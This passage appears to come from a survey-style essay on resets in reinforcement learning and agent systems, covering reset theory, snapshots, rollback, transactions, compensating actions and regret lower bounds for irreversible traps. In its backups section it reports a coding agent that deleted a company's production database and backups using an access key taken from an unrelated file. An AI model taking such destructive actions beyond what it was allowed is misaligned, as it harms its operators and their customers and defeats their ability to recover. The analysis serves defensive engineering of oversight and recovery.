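Any reset that is useful for learning must therefore leave the agent's memory intact. This memory belongs to the persistent part of the state and helps by carrying effects from one episode to the next. The theory assumes that only the learning algorithm writes to it. But if the office agent keeps notes on what customers tell it, a customer's false claim about a 90% discount can survive every reset of the machine.

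A reset should also clear some of the learner's internal state. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) deals with rewards that depend on past events. The learner represents this dependence with a small diagram whose current node summarises the relevant events so far. A reset returns both the true diagram and the learner's hypothesis about it to their start nodes. The learner has to keep its learned hypothesis, but if it also kept its current node, it would expect rewards for things it had done in an earlier episode.

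### Returning to any visited state

A snapshot taken mid-task lets the learner return to that point instead of to s₀. Theorists call this local simulator access, in which the learner may start an episode from any state it has already visited.

On the chain of 20 steps, a complete reset returns the learner to the last position it had reached before failing. The learner needs two tries and one return per position on average, so it reaches the end after about 60 steps instead of 2.1 million. This speedup applies only to learning. A policy that later has to work without the simulator still takes 2.1 million steps on average to reach the goal.

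*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies environments with so many states that the learner rarely visits the same one twice by chance. The learner has a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate g predicts the total future reward from taking any action a in any state x and then acting optimally.

To test a candidate g, the learner compares g(x, a) with the reward it receives plus g's prediction for the best action in the next state. Because the next state is random, even the true function rarely matches on a single transition, and the squared mismatch includes both this noise and the candidate's real error. With a local simulator, the learner can return to x, repeat the action K times and average the results, which divides the variance of the noise by K.

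Their algorithm SimGolf eliminates candidates by such tests. It requires that the true function be among the candidates and that the environment have a small coverability coefficient C. This means that for each step of the episode there is some distribution over states and actions such that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the distribution does. To come within ε of the best expected reward per episode, SimGolf needs on the order of

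H⁵ · C² · log(N/δ) / ε⁴

samples, up to further logarithms, where N is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For H = 10, C = 20 and ε = 1, that is 40 million times the logarithm, and halving ε multiplies the figure by 16.

The result makes it possible to learn in exogenous block MDPs, where a small number of hidden states determine the rewards but the observations also contain changing noise that the learner cannot influence, such as passers-by in a robot's camera image. Earlier algorithms needed additional assumptions, for instance that the hidden states change deterministically. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that learning from ordinary episodes fails under the same conditions, but they have not proved that the local simulator is necessary. SimGolf also needs impractical amounts of computation. The paper's second algorithm is efficient but requires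 stronger assumptions.

### Which states can a reset produce?

A local simulator cannot take the learner anywhere it has not already been. With exploratory resets, the learner can also start at step h of an episode from a given distribution μ_h over states, which may include states it has never visited. This helps only if the distribution covers the states that matter. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage by the concentrability coefficient

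C_conc = sup over policies π in Π, steps h and states x of d_h^π(x) / μ_h(x),

where Π is the set of policies under consideration and d_h^π(x) is the probability that policy π is in state x at step h. If a learner's average error under μ_h is e, its average error under the states that π visits is at most C_conc · e. For example, if a good policy is in a certain state 30% of the time and the reset produces that state 0.1% of the time, the coefficient is at least 300.

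If the reset never produces the state, the ratio is 0.3/0 and the coefficient is infinite. Suppose the operators of the office agent start episodes from disk images. A good sales policy often leads to customers who have agreed to a contract, but loading a disk image does not make anyone agree to one. Even if the agent's error is very small in the states that the disk images produce, it may treat customers under contract badly. The agent may still learn to deal with these customers if it meets them in ordinary episodes, but a guarantee based on the coefficient no longer applies.

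Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare five grades of access to the environment. Their learner receives a set of policies and has to find one nearly as good as the best in the set, which need not contain an optimal policy. Some results require the set to be policy complete, meaning that for every policy π in the set and every step h, the set also contains a policy that takes the best action at step h in every state, if π is followed afterwards.

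| Access | Where the learner may start | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start | The usual starting distribution | Exponential in H |
| Local simulator | Also any state it has visited | Exponential in H, even if the set is policy complete |
| Exploratory resets | The usual start, or a distribution μ_h with a small C_conc | Polynomial if the set is policy complete; otherwise it can be exponential in H |
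| Hybrid resets | Any visited state, or a distribution μ_h that meets a stricter coverage condition | Polynomial in block MDPs, for any set of policies |
| Generative model | Any state and action it names, for one transition at a time | Exponential in H, even if the set is policy complete |

The exponential lower bounds for a generative model and for exploratory resets apply to deterministic algorithms that must output a policy from the set. The proofs use environments in which one secret sequence of H actions earns the reward. Each hidden state can appear in so many forms that the learner practically never sees the same form twice, so it can't tell whether it is still following the sequence.

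With a generative model, the learner can inspect any form, but in the environments that Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct, the wrong path has 2^H times as many forms as the right one. For H = 30, a form picked at random belongs to the right path about once in a billion tries. A distribution with good coverage exists in these environments, but the learner cannot construct it from a reasonable number of queries.

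In the lower bound for exploratory resets, the learner instead receives a distribution of starting states with C_conc = 6. A quarter of the starts are on the right path, half are on the wrong path, where the average reward is ½, and a quarter are in decoy states that no policy can reach from the ordinary start. The decoys behave like the right path except that the final reward is reversed. The secret sequence therefore earns ¼ · 1 + ½ · ½ + ¼ · 0 = ½. Every other fixed sequence of actions also earns ½, so resetting to states that never occur in use can cancel out the evidence the learner needs.

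If the learner can also return to a visited state, it can repeat an action there and find out which kind of state it is in. Hybrid resets allow this. In block MDPs, where a small number of hidden states produce all the observations, they make learning possible with a polynomial number of samples. The coverage condition is stricter than requiring a small C_conc, because μ_h must cover every state that any single transition can reach.

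### Ending an episode early

Operators can also use resets to keep a learner away from parts of the environment it does not need. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies emergency stops, which end the episode without further reward whenever the learner leaves a chosen set of permitted states. The learner then has to explore only those states. One regret bound the paper cites for the episodic setting is √(HSAT) + H²S²A, where S is the number of states. If the stops reduce S from 500 to 50, the first term falls by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of 100.

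In return, the learner may lose access to some good policies. Suppose an expert policy visits state s at least once in an episode with probability h(s). Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the best policy under the stops earns at most

H · (sum of h(s) over all forbidden states)

less per episode than the expert. The expert itself would do no worse under the stops unless it entered a forbidden state. The probability of that is at most the sum, and the loss is at most H, since no step is worth more than 1. If the expert never visits the forbidden states, the stops cost nothing compared with the expert.

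The loss recurs in every episode. With H = 100 and a sum of 0.01, it can be 1 unit per episode, or 0.01 per step, so regret against the expert may still grow linearly, with a small slope. To limit this, the operators can use the stops only at the beginning, then let the learner continue in the full environment.

The operators can also derive the stops from recordings of an expert, using only the states it visited. They forbid the states that appear in the fewest recordings until the estimated probabilities of visiting them add up to a chosen allowance ξ. With n recordings and S states, the loss per episode is then at most (ξ + ε)H with probability at least 1 − S · exp(−2ε²n/S²). For S = 100, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this bound requires about 15 million recordings. Ainsworth and colleagues found in experiments that performance depended little on the number of recordings. On a slippery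 grid with holes from which the learner escaped with probability 0.01 per step, learning with stops took far fewer samples than learning without them and reduced final performance only slightly.

An emergency stop takes effect only after the learner has entered a forbidden state, so it comes too late to prevent damage that the reset does not undo, such as an email the office agent has already sent.

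## What do sandboxes, snapshots and rollback actually reset?

The operators of an office agent can save and restore only parts of their own system. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models such a restore. The agent system has several components, including the conversation history, files and running programs. A checkpoint records the state of some of these components, and a restore returns them to their recorded states. The other components keep their current state or rebuild it, and the restore does not change the outside world.

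Let x be the state of everything the mechanism restores, and y the state of everything else, the persistent part. A partial reset turns (x, y) into (x₀, y), where x₀ is the saved state, while a complete reset would also return y to y₀.

Suppose the office agent has to arrange a sales visit. The operators take a snapshot of its machine at 9:00. The agent then books a flight, pays the $400 fare and emails the customer the date. At 9:10 the operators notice that it chose the wrong week and restore the snapshot.

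| Item | At 9:00 | At 9:10 | After the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task list | Visit to arrange | Visit arranged | Visit to arrange |
| Booking number in the agent's notes | None | Present | None |
| Copy of the email on the machine | None | Present | None |
| Airline's reservation system | No seat | One seat, wrong week | One seat, wrong week |
| Company's bank account | $5,000 | $4,600 | $4,600 |
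| Customer's inbox | No message | Wrong date | Wrong date |
| Customer's plans | Nothing arranged | Wrong week kept free | Wrong week kept free |

The restore reverses the first three rows and leaves the last four, producing a combination that didn't exist at 9:00 or at 9:10. The agent sees the same task list as at 9:00, when booking a flight was the right next step, so it books and pays for a second seat. It has also lost the booking number it would need to cancel the first one. Wu and colleagues call the first problem effect replay and the second an orphaned effect. Here the partial reset leaves the company worse off than no reset, because at 9:10 the agent still had a record of what it needed to correct.

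### Isolation and reversal

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the programs inside it can change outside. This isolation prevents changes to y, while snapshots and rollback provide reversal by undoing changes to x. A system can have one without the other. The machine in the example had reversal but wasn't isolated, so its email reached the customer. If a machine is isolated by having no network connection but has no saved copies, the agent can't write to anyone but can still permanently delete a folder.

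If the isolation is perfect, restoring x undoes everything the agent has done. Even then, the reset may be incomplete in the theory's sense, because y also changes on its own. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent with a saved list of employees who may receive confidential documents. If someone leaves the company and the operators then restore the agent, it works from an outdated list.

Because perfect isolation would also block the agent's useful work, operators have to let some actions through, and for those they depend on reversal.

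### Containers, virtual machines and checkpoints

A container is an isolated set of files and running programs that shares its host computer's operating system. Operators start it from an image, a fixed template, and reset it by deleting it and starting a new one from the same image. This discards every change the agent made inside the container, including changes nobody knew about. It does not undo changes to storage that operators attached to keep data after the container is deleted. A company's customer database is often kept on such storage, so starting a new container does not restore records deleted from it.

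Re-creating only some components can also leave a saved result that may not apply to the current version of what was checked. In another example from Wu and colleagues, an agent checks a configuration file, and the software framework that runs the agent records that the file is valid. After a crash, the system rebuilds the files from a template, while the framework restores its record. The agent may then use a version of the file it never checked.

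A virtual-machine snapshot usually covers more. E2B, a company that provides cloud sandboxes for agents, takes snapshots that record a sandbox's whole file system and memory, including running programs. Restoring a snapshot starts a new sandbox from this record. An agent that runs outside the sandbox and only sends commands to it keeps its own memory after a restore, so it may rely on files that no longer exist.

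Operators can also save individual programs. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, reviews methods for programs that exchange messages. Suppose program P sends a message to program Q and then returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message. Q now holds a message that P has no record of sending, so Q has to return to an earlier checkpoint too. If Q has sent messages of its own, their recipients may have to do the same, and in the worst case the whole system returns to its initial state. Engineers call this the domino effect. One way to avoid it is to coordinate the checkpoints so that together they record a consistent state of all the programs. But this works only among programs that take part, so it can't reset what a customer has learned from reading an email.

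Many agent frameworks save less than this. LangGraph and CrewAI record the conversation, intermediate results and progress on the task, but not the files the agent works on. Hermes and Cline save the project files, and Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If a user restores only the files, the agent may still have a note that all tests passed, even though the code is back to a version from before the fix.

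Wu and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur. They ran 347 tasks in each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint left out internal state that mattered for continuing the task. In 28%, all of them with Hermes or Cline, the recorded parts were inconsistent with each other. E2B's snapshots of the whole sandbox had neither problem, but in 55 of its 347 runs, the restored agent depended on outside conditions that had changed since the snapshot. A broader snapshot makes x larger and more consistent, but it doesn't restore those outside conditions.

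### Transactions and Gray's three classes of action

Databases offer a stricter form of reversal through transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent. Before then, the database can abort the transaction and undo every change, for instance by restoring the earlier values from a log.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorts actions by what an abort has to do about them:

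- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones that the system can undo and must undo if the transaction aborts.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones that nothing can undo.

Gray illustrates the difference with the myth of Theseus, who unrolls a ball of string on his way into the labyrinth. He can undo his entry by following the string back out, but this does not revive the Minotaur he has killed.

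An action's class can change over time. Gray counts committing a transaction as a real action, so a change to a customer record is protected while the transaction is open, but an abort can't undo it after the commit. If the office agent commits after every step, operators who later notice a mistake can't undo it by aborting. The agent could keep the transaction open longer, but other programs may then have to wait for the records it has locked.

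An action's class also depends on who controls the system. For the airline, a flight booking is a protected action until its database commits. For the office agent's operators, it is a real action as soon as the agent sends the request, because they can't abort a transaction in the airline's database.

### The output commit problem

Nothing can undo a real action, so a recoverable system has to control when it performs one. Elnozahy and colleagues treat everything outside the system, such as printers and cash machines, as a single "outside world process" that cannot roll back or take part in recovery. Before the system sends this process a message, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. This requirement is known as the output commit problem, and to meet it the system has to delay each message until it has written enough information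 to permanent storage to recover that state.

If the office agent's machine saved nothing after 9:00 and crashed at 9:10, it would restart with no record of the email. If it had instead saved its state just before sending, it would restart from that point and only need to check whether the email went out.

This rule protects against crashes but does little about mistakes. Elnozahy and colleagues define recovery as correct if the system's internal state is consistent with its observable behaviour before the failure. After a crash at 9:10, correct recovery therefore leaves the agent with a record of the flight. The operators in the example instead want to return to a state from before the wrong booking. To do that without a mismatch, they would have to hold back each request until they were sure it was right.

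How much such a delay helps depends on how quickly people find mistakes. The following calculation has no published source. Suppose the agent writes 100 emails a day, two of them wrong, and in each hour of delay reviewers catch half of the wrong emails that remain. A four-hour delay lets through one in 16 of the wrong emails, or about one every eight days. Each additional hour halves that number but also holds up every correct email for another hour.

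Holding back an action creates another problem for a learner, because it also delays the evidence that the action would produce. In the heaven and hell example, reviewers who cannot tell the two actions apart in advance face the same choice however long they wait.

### Compensating actions

Gray writes that once a transaction has committed, only further transactions can alter its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, it makes another payment for the difference. Gray calls these compensating transactions and compares them to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an old entry and correct errors with a new one. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he named drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of real actions, which can at best be compensated.

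In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which divide a long task into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each transaction commits separately and has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the task fails after the third step, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order. This avoids keeping one transaction open for hours, but other people can see and react to the intermediate states. For example, an airline may turn away a passenger because a saga has reserved the last seat, even if the saga later releases it.

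For the sales visit, the agent can send the customer a correction and cancel the flight. If the airline keeps a $50 fee, the bank account ends up at $4,950. The customer has read two messages with different dates and may trust the company a little less. So compensation takes y to a third state that may be almost as good as y₀.

In the theory, a compensating action is an ordinary MDP action that provides a way out of some bad states. Third parties often decide whether such an action is available, as an airline does through its refund policy. Compensating also requires a record of what the agent has done. Restoring a snapshot can erase that record, so operators should compensate before restoring or keep the record outside the snapshot.

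### Agents that do not repeat themselves

Recovery is easier if a restarted program repeats its earlier steps exactly. Elnozahy and colleagues describe systems that log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and replay the log after a crash. The program is deterministic between these events, so replaying the log restores its earlier state. Outside services often rely on exact repetition too. A program can attach a unique reference number to a payment request, so that the bank pays only once if the same request arrives twice.

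Language models undermine this protection. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware rounding differences can change a model's output even at the setting meant to make it deterministic. After a restore, an agent may therefore write a new request with a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested this using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The checkpoint was just before the payment. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials with one model are too few to establish a precise rate of duplicate payments after a restore (at 95% confidence, it could be as low as 74%), but the comparison links the duplicates to the restore.

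They also tested single-use approvals. A restore can bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In both trials, a simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse, because the list is in the persistent part, which the restore does not change.

Related faults also occur outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found reports of them in 12 agent frameworks, including tools that ran again when an agent resumed and emails that CrewAI sent twice. None of the 12 frameworks ensures that an external action happens exactly once.

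The paper proposes ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without sending the request. If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it unless the work explicitly continues as a new branch. The paper does not evaluate an implementation of ACRFence, and it notes that the language model could misjudge requests.

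Even a reliable log won't match what happened if the system crashes between taking an action and recording it. An agent that acts first may repeat the action after the crash, while one that records first may never take it. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between these two steps, involving payments, messages and changes to online resources. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 of them when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it recorded first.

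These rates apply only to crashes at the worst moment, but they show that the agent's system can't solve the problem just by reordering its steps. The outside service has to help. For example, the agent's system can store a reference number before it sends the payment and reuse that number after a crash, provided the bank recognises the repeat. This prevents a second payment but doesn't undo the first.

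Wu and colleagues found that the restore erased the record of a lasting outside effect in only 40 of their 1,735 ordinary runs (2.3%). But most of the tasks dealt with local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that makes bookings, sends payments and writes to customers all day has far more opportunities for this failure.

Research on agents has so far concentrated on problems other than rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. The 27 include methods that merely revert a fact in the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues conclude that methods for undoing effects outside the system are rarer still.

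### Backups within the agent's reach

Backups let operators restore data from days or months ago. The cloud hosting company Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its help page *Backups*. If an agent enters a wrong price and nobody notices for 100 days, every remaining scheduled backup contains the error.

Restoring a backup can also create mismatches between the database and the outside world. If the latest backup is 20 hours old and customers have placed 200 orders since, restoring it removes those orders from the database, but the customers still expect their goods. With a continuous archive of changes, operators can restore the database to a moment just before the damage and lose less data. At Railway, operators have to choose a backup carefully because restoring it removes all newer backups, although the previous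 copy of the live data remains.

All of this assumes that the backups still exist. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The founder's account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent ran into a problem with login details during a routine task and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access key from an unrelated file. The founder had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. He said the backups were stored in the same volume as the data and were deleted with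 it.

Railway's account differs on the last point. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But for more than a day, neither the customer nor the agent could carry out the reset the backups were supposed to provide.

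In the theory's terms, the agent had reached a state in which its operators' RESET action failed. More backups of the same kind would not have helped. If three copies each fail independently with probability 1%, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if a single key can delete all three, the chance of losing them is at least the chance that someone misuses the key.

Railway has since changed the interface the agent used so that a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can cancel it until then. In Gray's terms, deleting a volume is now a protected action for two days and a real one afterwards. The recovery restored only the data, and PocketOS's customers still had to run their businesses without the system during the outage.

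The table compares the mechanisms with the five properties of the reset in the theory.

| Mechanism | Restores everything that matters? | Comes whatever the agent did? | Out of the agent's reach? | Free? | Spares the learner's memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating a container | Only what is inside; attached storage and the outside world stay changed | Yes, if operators do it on a fixed schedule | If the agent can't change the image or the host | Nearly; it takes a restart | Only if the memory lies outside the container |
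| Virtual-machine snapshot | Disk and usually memory and running programs; the outside world stays changed | Yes, if operators restore on a fixed schedule | If the agent can't delete snapshots | Storage and a short pause | Only if the memory lies outside the machine |
| Process or framework checkpoint | Only the selected components, which may not fit together | Usually only after a crash or on request | If the agent can't change the saved copies | Nearly, but the agent may repeat outside actions | Often not, since the conversation may go back too |
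| Aborting a database transaction | Only uncommitted changes in that database | No; it is impossible after the commit | No, if the agent decides when to commit | Other programs may have to wait | Yes, if the memory is not part of the transaction |
| Restoring from backup | Stored data up to the last backup | Only if someone notices the damage before the backups expire | Only if the agent's access keys can't delete them | Downtime and the loss of newer data | Yes, unless the memory is in the restored data |
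| Compensating action | Nothing exactly; it offsets some outside effects | Only for recorded actions that someone knows how to offset | Depends on other people and organisations | Fees, work and goodwill | Yes, and it needs a record of past actions |

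## Does resetting part of the state protect a learner from traps?

Resetting part of the state does not, in general, protect a learner from traps. A partial reset removes a trap only if it restores the part of the state that keeps the learner trapped, and none of the engineered mechanisms restores the outside world. If one action permanently damages the outside world and the learner can't tell which action it is, the learner's regret grows linearly, however often the operators reset everything else.

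### Partial resets as part of one long run

The state is again (x, y), where x is the resettable part and y is the persistent part. An action a leads from (x, y) to (x′, y′) with probability p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) and earns a reward that may also depend on both parts. After every H steps, the partial reset takes (x, y) to (x₀, y), and this is treated as an ordinary transition within a single run. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses this way of modelling episodes, which describes the environment the learner learns in as well as the one-off task it is learning.

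Let y_k be the persistent part of the state at the start of episode k. Because x always starts at x₀, y_k contains everything the environment retains from earlier episodes. If the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, its expected total reward for the episode and the distribution of the next persistent state, y_(k+1), depend only on π_k and y_k.

This is again an MDP, but it has no resets. Its states are the persistent states, each step lasts one episode, and each action is a complete policy for an episode. (This derivation has no published source.) A trap in this MDP is a set of persistent states that the learner cannot leave, whatever it does within an episode, and in which the best achievable reward per episode is lower. The partial reset has no effect on such a trap, but it does remove traps that lie entirely in x, such as a deleted folder on the office agent's machine.

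*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that works this way. Its agents learn to operate smartphones. A complete reset of a phone takes several minutes, so after each episode the system only returns the phone to the home screen. Changes to files or the clipboard may carry over into the next episode. Occasional hard resets clear these changes, but no reset of the phone can take back a post that the agent has published on social media. Files therefore belong to y between hard resets, and published posts belong to y permanently. This persistence may help prepare agents for real conditions, as Beechey and colleagues believe, but it also means that theorems about complete resets do not cover the training.

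### The two-environment argument for the persistent part

The heaven and hell argument applies to y almost unchanged. Suppose the office agent sends one customer an offer every day through one of two mailing services, A and B, and the customer's rules permit only one of them. If an offer arrives through the other, the customer permanently removes the company from its list of suppliers. The agent does not know which service the rules permit, and it has nobody to ask.

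The agent earns 1 unit for each offer it makes through the permitted service. If it ever makes an offer through the other service, it earns nothing for that offer or for anything it does afterwards. Every evening the operators restore the agent's machine from a snapshot, but they keep the agent's notes elsewhere, so the agent remembers what it has tried. The machine is x, and the customer's list of suppliers is y.

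The earlier calculation now applies with K episodes in place of T steps. If the agent uses service A on the first day with probability p, its regret is at least pK if the rules permit only B and at least (1 − p)K if they permit only A. In the worse environment, its regret is therefore at least K/2, or 125 units over 250 working days. If the operators could also restore the customer's list every evening, the agent would lose at most 1 unit, because it could try A once and switch to B if that failed. If they restored nothing, the lower bound would again be 125 units, so resetting only the machine does not help in this example.

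The variable x does not appear in the proof. The bound would be the same even if the operators restored the machine every minute or returned it to any earlier snapshot, and even if the agent had a perfect model of its own machine. None of this would change the customer's list or reveal the rules to the agent.

### Adding a safe action

Suppose the agent can also phone the customer, which earns ½ unit a day and never breaks the rules. An agent that always phones avoids the trap but earns K/2 over K days, while the best policy earns K, so the agent's regret is K/2.

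Phoning for a while and then trying a mailing service does not help either. As with waiting in the heaven and hell example, the agent learns nothing from phoning about which choice is right. Each day of phoning adds ½ unit of regret, so the regret averaged over the two environments is at least K/2 no matter when the agent stops phoning. The safe action removes the risk of losing the customer, but the regret is still linear in K.

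### The same result in online learning

This lower bound is a known theorem in another form. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies a player who chooses an action X_t in each round t and suffers a loss f_t(X₁, …, X_t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on every action the player has taken so far. Theorists call the source of the losses the adversary, though here it fixes all the functions f_t in advance. Each round corresponds to an episode. The player starts every round afresh, and only the adversary's memory of past actions, which corresponds to y, persists.

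The usual measure in this field compares the player's loss with that of a fixed action y, but leaves the player's history as it was:

ordinary regret = E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_(t−1), y) ].

(In these formulas, y is an action and not the persistent part.) Policy regret replaces the history as well:

policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

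The last sum is what the player would have lost by choosing y from the start, with the adversary reacting to those choices. If the losses depend only on the current action, the two measures are equal.

Arora and colleagues prove that for every player there is an adversary against which policy regret grows linearly. The adversary picks an action a that the player chooses in the first round with some positive probability p. It assigns a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round it assigns a loss of 1 if the player's first action was a, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the player's later actions. The player's expected loss over T rounds is therefore p(T − 1). Always choosing another action would give a loss of 0, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With two actions, the adversary can pick one with p of at least ½, which makes the expected loss over 251 rounds at least 125.

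With k actions, this construction guarantees a loss of only about T/k, because the adversary punishes a single action. The bound is stronger if the adversary punishes every action except one, though this result has no published source. At least one action has a probability of at most 1/k of being chosen in the first round. If that action is the only harmless one, the expected loss is at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1). With 100 untried actions, the player loses on average at least 99% of the rounds after the first.

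A Markov game is an MDP in which a second party also acts. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove the same lower bound for Markov games in which every episode begins in the same state and lasts H steps. This is a partial reset in the strict sense, because it resets the game's state but not the opponent's memory. Their opponent plays one strategy forever if the learner's first policy was a particular one, and a different strategy otherwise. As they put it, the learner could earn more only by going back in time. Later work, such as Arora's *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), therefore assumes limits on how long the opponent's memory lasts.

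### Why an evaluation by episodes finds nothing wrong

In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the player's ordinary regret is zero. From the second round on, the loss depends only on the first action, so no other action in the current round would have lowered it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note the same about their construction.

Suppose the office agent's operators review its work every evening by calculating what each alternative action would have earned that day. If the agent lost the customer on the first day, they find a loss of 1 unit for that day. On the other 249 days, every alternative would also have earned nothing, so they find no further mistakes. To see the full loss, they would have to compare this customer with a similar one the agent has never written to.

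An agent that minimizes ordinary regret may learn to do damage. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that discovers an action after which the adversary always makes every action in the next round as bad as possible. If the algorithm keeps repeating this action, its regret stops growing, because all the alternatives have become equally bad.

Conversely, ordinary regret can be high for the better agent. In the earlier example of honest and pushy selling, an honest agent has zero policy regret over 50 days. Its ordinary regret is 500 units, because switching to pushy selling on any given day would have earned 10 more units that day. An operator who selected agents by ordinary regret would pick the pushy one, although it earns less over the whole period.

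Plaut and colleagues classify measures of this kind as a hidden way of assuming that all errors are recoverable. Malik, Li and Singh (2022) go further in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, writing that ordinary regret "lacks meaningful interpretation" when the environment reacts to the learner's past actions.

### Resets that lead to more resets

Sometimes a trap does its damage by forcing repeated resets. Nguyen and Cheng, in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, study learners that continue each episode from where the last one ended and need an outside reset only when they enter certain undesirable states. In a footnote, they construct an environment in which some first actions avoid resets for good, but the learner has a constant probability q of choosing one that leads to a reset. That reset puts the learner in a state s†, which is not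 itself undesirable, but every action there leads to another reset back to s†.

From then on every episode contains a reset, so the expected number of resets over K episodes is at least about qK. If the learner's first choice is between two actions it can't tell apart, q is at least ½ in the worse of the two possible environments, so 1,000 episodes contain at least about 500 resets on average.

A block-stacking robot could end up in this position if it knocks a block off the table and the operators put only its arm back. The robot can move again, but every later attempt to build the full stack fails and ends in another reset. Nguyen and Cheng exclude such starting states by assumption. This assumption is about y, and the operators cannot satisfy it by resetting the arm more often.

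### Does the environment have to be hostile?

Despite the word "adversary", these results aren't limited to environments designed to harm the learner. In the published proofs, the choice of environment depends on the learner's algorithm, but the supplier example uses two fixed environments, and neither responds to the algorithm. The customer applies the same rule to every supplier. The agent loses because it doesn't know the rule and can't undo the first violation.

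Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that real opponents usually pursue their own interests. They consider two players who both use learning algorithms with sublinear ordinary regret. If changing the other side's last m moves alters each algorithm's choices only slightly, both players also have sublinear policy regret. However, their version of policy regret changes only the player's last m actions and keeps the earlier history fixed. In the supplier example with m = 5, it would count the first five lost days and ignore the other 245. The result therefore offers no protection against a trap the learner entered long ago.

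Linear losses also occur when the rewards are purely random. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) considers a learner that starts with a budget B and repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option has a fixed distribution of gains and losses between −1 and 1, and the draws are independent, so only the budget carries over from one round to the next. The learner has to stop when the budget reaches zero. Riou and colleagues prove that for every learner, there are distributions under which some other learner earns more by an amount proportional to T.

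The learner has to survive long enough to find out which option earns the most. Suppose one option wins 1 unit with probability 0.1, loses 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise changes nothing. Another wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. The first earns 0.09 per round on average and the second 0.2. By the standard formula for random walks, a learner that starts with 5 units and always uses the first option eventually goes bankrupt with probability 0.00001, compared with 0.13 for the second. Riou and colleagues recommend playing for survival first and for earnings once the balance is large. They also note that if the initial budget is larger than T, bankruptcy is impossible and the usual guarantees return, so a large enough reserve can remove this trap without any reset.

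### Does prior knowledge help?

It does. As in the heaven and hell example, a lower chance of error reduces the expected regret but leaves it linear in the number of episodes, K. To keep the expected regret to √K, the agent's chance of error would have to be at most 1/√K, or one in a thousand for a million episodes.

These figures would be the same if the operators never restored the machine, so the protection comes from the prior knowledge, not the reset. Plaut and colleagues describe two kinds of work that rely on such knowledge. Some papers assume that the learner knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and that knowledge would solve the supplier example. Others assume that it knows one fully safe policy and is periodically reset. If the reset is partial, this is not enough in the supplier example, because phoning is a fully safe policy but never reveals which mailing service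 the customer permits.

### How large must the damage be?

Not every lasting change to y is a trap. The calculations below vary the damage in the supplier example without the phone option. They have no published source.

Suppose first that the wrong choice permanently lowers the customer's orders by a small amount g per day. The same argument gives a regret of at least gK/2, which is still linear in K but grows slowly when g is small. With g = 0.01, this bound is 1.25 units over 250 days, whereas ordinary learning regret of √K would be about 16 units. The bound exceeds √K only after 4/g² = 40,000 episodes, so an operator who plans to run the agent for a year may reasonably ignore the permanent loss.

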